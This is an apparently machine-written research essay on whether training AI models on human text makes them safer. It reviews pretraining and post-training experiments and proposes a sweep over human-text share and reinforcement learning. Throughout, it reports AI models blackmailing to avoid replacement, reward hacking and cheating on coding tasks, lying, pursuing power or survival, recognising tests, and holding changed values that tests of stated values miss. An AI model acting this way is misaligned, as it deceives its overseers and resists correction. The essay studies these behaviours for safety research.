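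Thirty minutes is less than a millionth of 63 years, but this doesn't show that a human share of 0.0001% would be safe. The penalty compared the agents with the human model throughout training. *SPACeR* (2025) applies a similar penalty at every time step, using a pretrained model of human driving. Ordinary pretraining on a mixture of texts includes no such comparison, so a language model that read the same tiny proportion of human text might learn nothing from it.

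These results support one part of the claim that imitation makes AI systems safer. They suggest that an agent trained only on a reward can behave in ways that don't fit with how people behave, and that human examples can correct this. The correction may be easier in driving than elsewhere, because which side of the road to use is a convention that a little data settles. Accepting a shutdown isn't that kind of convention, and no operator tried to stop any of these cars.

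### The shapes so far

Few of these experiments tested enough different amounts of an ingredient to plot a curve of its effect, and none varied the human share of pretraining text by more than about one percentage point. The clearest curves come from experiments on post-training and driving, where the ingredient works quite differently from a share of pretraining text.

| Ingredient varied | Doses | Outcome | Shape seen |
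|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about aligned AI in pretraining | 0 and about 1% | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% in base models | Two points, so no shape |
| Documents about misaligned AI in pretraining | 0 and about 1% | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, but after post-training were 27% instead of 35% | Two points, with the direction reversed by post-training |
| First-person comments from the start of pretraining | 0 and 0.55% | Risky choices fell by about 2 points in smaller models and 18 in larger ones | Two points at each scale |
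| Safety examples in post-training | 0 to 60% | Jailbreaks became less successful, while moral choices hardly changed | Saturating for jailbreaks, flat for moral choices |
| Villainous material in fine-tuning, as human pages or synthetic answers | 1,000 examples of either kind | Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time with human pages and 10.4% with synthetic ones | A comparison of types, not doses |
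| A model's own unchecked output in fine-tuning | 0 to 50% | Accuracy and calibration worsened | Reported threshold at 20 to 30%, from inconsistent numbers |
| Pull toward human driving | None, partial, and imitation only | 67%, 76% and 44% of agents reached their destination | Humped |
| Amount of human driving behind the pull | 0 to 30 hours | At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to between 0.6 and 0.8% | Saturating after about 30 minutes |

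## Would the differences survive later training?

People use assistants, not base models, so a curve measured on base models is useful only if the differences survive post-training. Post-training could shrink or enlarge them, or reverse them, as it did for the model that Tice and colleagues trained on stories about misaligned AI. Their post-training did not include the long reinforcement learning on maths and code that commercial models now go through.

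### After reasoning training

OpenAI filled this gap using documents from Tice's collection. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems behave well, another on as many documents in which they behave badly, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question-answering. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The finished models were about equally capable, so capability is unlikely to explain any other differences between them.

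On Tice's two-option questions, the model trained on text about good AI chose the aligned option most often, and the one trained on text about bad AI chose it least often. The gaps between models were smaller than Tice's, especially on the textbook questions, and all three models chose the aligned option far more often than Tice's models had.

The effect largely disappeared in seven tests that used conversations or written scenarios. One of these, a test for deception, used situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. The model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI scored about the same on five of the seven. The good-AI model was less likely to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents on every test, so perhaps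 training on any text about AI misbehaviour helps a model recognize it.

On average across tests of the models as agents, the three models didn't differ significantly either. Some of these tests measured reward hacking with coding problems that have no honest solution, for example because the program would have to run impossibly fast, so a model that passes must have cheated.

OpenAI's researchers call these results preliminary and suggest that 340 million tokens may be too few, that documents added earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect, and that the documents could make models better at recognizing tests rather than safer. The number of tokens is probably not the whole explanation, because Tice's team added 500 million tokens at the very end of pretraining and still saw a clear effect after post-training. But OpenAI doesn't say how much text its model had already been trained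 on, so the documents could have been a much smaller share of the total. The three versions had the same pretraining, and therefore the same share of human text.

### Reverting to pretraining

There is also evidence that pretraining has a stronger hold on a model than post-training does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them stretches the weaker spring more. In the comparison, each spring is a dataset, and a larger dataset makes a stiffer spring:

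size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If a model's pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than its post-training data, a little further training should disturb what it learned in post-training about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. In one, Ji's team fine-tuned Llama models on three equal parts of a dataset and saved a snapshot after each part. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones, and later snapshots on answers from earlier ones. The later snapshots had the lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, which the team takes as a sign that models return to old behaviour more easily than they learn new behaviour. But some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and later snapshots may be better at predicting answers of any kind.

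In another experiment, the team fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models given the largest number of safe answers started out safest but deteriorated fastest and ended up least safe. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, and in snapshots of one model taken after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining rather than 2 trillion. But unsafe answers teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the deterioration may not come from pretraining. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data but not its content.

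A fairer test would use harmless material for the further training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished assistants on 60,000 examples from an educational chemistry dataset. All the models then made worse choices in moral dilemmas, but those trained on first-person comments from the start of pretraining still did better than the others. A sweep could include the same step. If Ji's theory is right, it should reveal differences between models with different shares of human text that post-training had hidden.

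### Toxic text can make correction easier

Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text shows how a curve can change direction. They kept the amount of clean web text constant as they added 4chan posts, and they tried several corrections besides strong steering. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
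| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training to prefer the better of two answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of internal activity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model without correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The most impressive figure, 2.6, is the least reliable, because strong steering made that model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering hardly affected prediction in either model, and it still left the 4chan model less than half as toxic as the other.

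With preference training, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 15% of the data, and it rose again at 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the benefit of adding 4chan text never exceeded two points.

Li's team suggests that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal activity. If v is the direction for a concept, its entanglement is

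E = largest value of |v · w| over all other concepts w

where every direction has length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with another concept. A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, so reducing one also damages the other. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the real models, simple classifiers detected toxicity in the internal activity slightly but significantly better after training on 4chan text.

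People wrote both the web pages and the 4chan posts, so this experiment varied the kind of human text, not the human share. But a similar reversal could happen in the sweep. If a polite language model writes the replacement text, a base model with a 10% human share might seem more honest than an all-human one because its training data contains fewer lies. It might also represent lying less well, which would make dishonesty harder to train away.

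### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because some tests resembled the training documents more closely than others. OpenAI's documents had their clearest effect on questions about the same situations. But resemblance can't fully explain the disagreement, because Anthropic got a lasting effect on tests that were unlike its documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the character Anthropic wants, and on stories about admirable AI systems. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet a large mixture of this material cut the blackmail rate in an agent test from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

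This reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov's team says that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, confirmed this for similar training. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that forbids gaming evaluations, but it still learned to cheat when they then rewarded it for solving coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They also rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the ordinary model gave harmful answers 82% of the time and the models trained on a constitution did so 60% of the time, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same.

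Some effects of the constitution training lasted. The constitution models' rate of lying barely rose after they learned to answer disguised requests, unlike the ordinary model's. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included the excuse that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The content of later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model that scored 60% on a compassion test after training on text about compassion for animals. Fine-tuning on general helpful answers lowered the score to 36%, while fine-tuning on code left it at 65%. Later training seems to weaken the effects of earlier training most when it covers similar material, so reinforcement learning on code might affect a model's honesty in conversation less than ordinary assistant training does.

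Even a few contrary examples can undo earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages by a charter of fair rules or by price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In later tests where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model chose the fair crew 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, it chose the fair crew only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter about as often when asked, so a test of stated values would not have detected the change.

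Baines's team also found that the effect of training on the charter depended on the method of later training. In a smaller model, training on the charter increased fair choices by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, reinforcement learning reduced the effect only slightly.

The results don't follow a clear pattern by model size. The charter documents had no effect on Baines's smallest model, with four billion parameters, at any dose, and the comments that Minder and colleagues added affected moral choices more in their larger model. Yet OpenAI found little lasting effect in a model that was probably more capable than any of Minder's.

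Ji's theory suggests a reason why these results may not carry over to the sweep. Later training should easily undo the effect of a few hundred million tokens added after pretraining. The human share describes the whole pretraining set, whose effect should be the hardest to undo. OpenAI's documents could therefore lose their effect while the difference between 100% and 10% human text persists. This is an extrapolation, because Ji's theory concerns how well a model predicts each dataset, not whether it is honest.

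### Measuring a surface

A laboratory should test every model as a base model, after fine-tuning, and at several points during reinforcement learning. The results would give a safety score, S(h, t), where h is the share of human text and t is the amount of later training. An ordinary dose-response curve shows how S changes with h at only one value of t.

Testing only the start and end of reinforcement learning could miss a temporary change. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested snapshots of OLMo-3 for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things useful for almost any goal, such as power or survival. The rate of this behavior rose early in post-training, then fell to 22% at step 800 of reinforcement learning, 17% at step 1,375 and 12% in the final model, which was below the rate after fine-tuning. With only 76 tasks, a single answer changes the rate by 1.3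 percentage points, so a sweep would need a larger test.

The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of t. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks near the limit of what a model can already do. A model with a 3% human share might solve almost nothing, earn almost no reward and barely change in 1,000 steps, so its character would look stable. This is another reason to include tasks that every model can solve. The laboratory should also record how much each model's outputs change during training.

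Four human shares, such as 3, 10, 30 and 100%, would be enough to plot a first surface. With one kind of replacement data and three seeds per share, that makes 12 pretrained models. Each should go through reinforcement learning at least twice, with different random seeds, so that random variation at this stage isn't mistaken for an effect of pretraining. A second fine-tuning set in which 2% of the examples reward dishonesty would show whether human text makes good behaviour harder to undo.

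### Does reinforcement learning dilute human decency?

The surface can also test the claim that reinforcement learning dilutes the decency a model learned from human text. The main quantity is the change in the gap between models with high and low human shares:

change in gap = [S(100%, after) − S(10%, after)] − [S(100%, before) − S(10%, before)]

Suppose the all-human model scores 80 on honesty before reinforcement learning and the 10% model scores 60, and that afterwards they score 50 and 45. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5 and both scores have fallen, as the dilution claim predicts. If both scores had risen to 90, the gap would have closed because later training taught honesty. If both had fallen by 20 points, the gap would still be 20, so reinforcement learning would have made both models less honest without weakening the benefit of human text.

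Even the first pattern could have other causes, so the experiment needs controls. A model that learns to cheat on a task that rewards cheating is only learning what it was rewarded for. Half of the runs should use tasks without loopholes, and the tests should cover behaviour that no task rewards, such as admitting a mistake in conversation. Another group of models should be trained to imitate correct solutions to the same problems for the same number of steps. If their honesty falls just as much, the cause is further training in general, not reinforcement learning.

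A last group could keep training on human text during reinforcement learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tried something similar with toy networks that had learned from human data to follow a rule of conduct. The networks were then rewarded only for finishing the task. Those that no longer trained on the human data went from almost never breaking the rule to almost always breaking it, while those that kept training on all of the human data continued to follow it. If dilution works the same way in language models, continuing to train on human text should prevent much of the decline.

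The dilution claim would gain strong support if honesty and corrigibility fell during reinforcement learning even when the tasks had no loopholes, fell more slowly in models that kept training on human text, and did not fall in the models that imitated solutions. It would be much weaker if long reinforcement learning on such tasks left both unchanged. So far the evidence leans against a simple version of it. OpenAI's three models improved during reinforcement learning on every conversation test except blackmail, although nothing in their training rewarded safe behaviour. But they may have become better at recognizing tests, and much longer training could still have the opposite effect.
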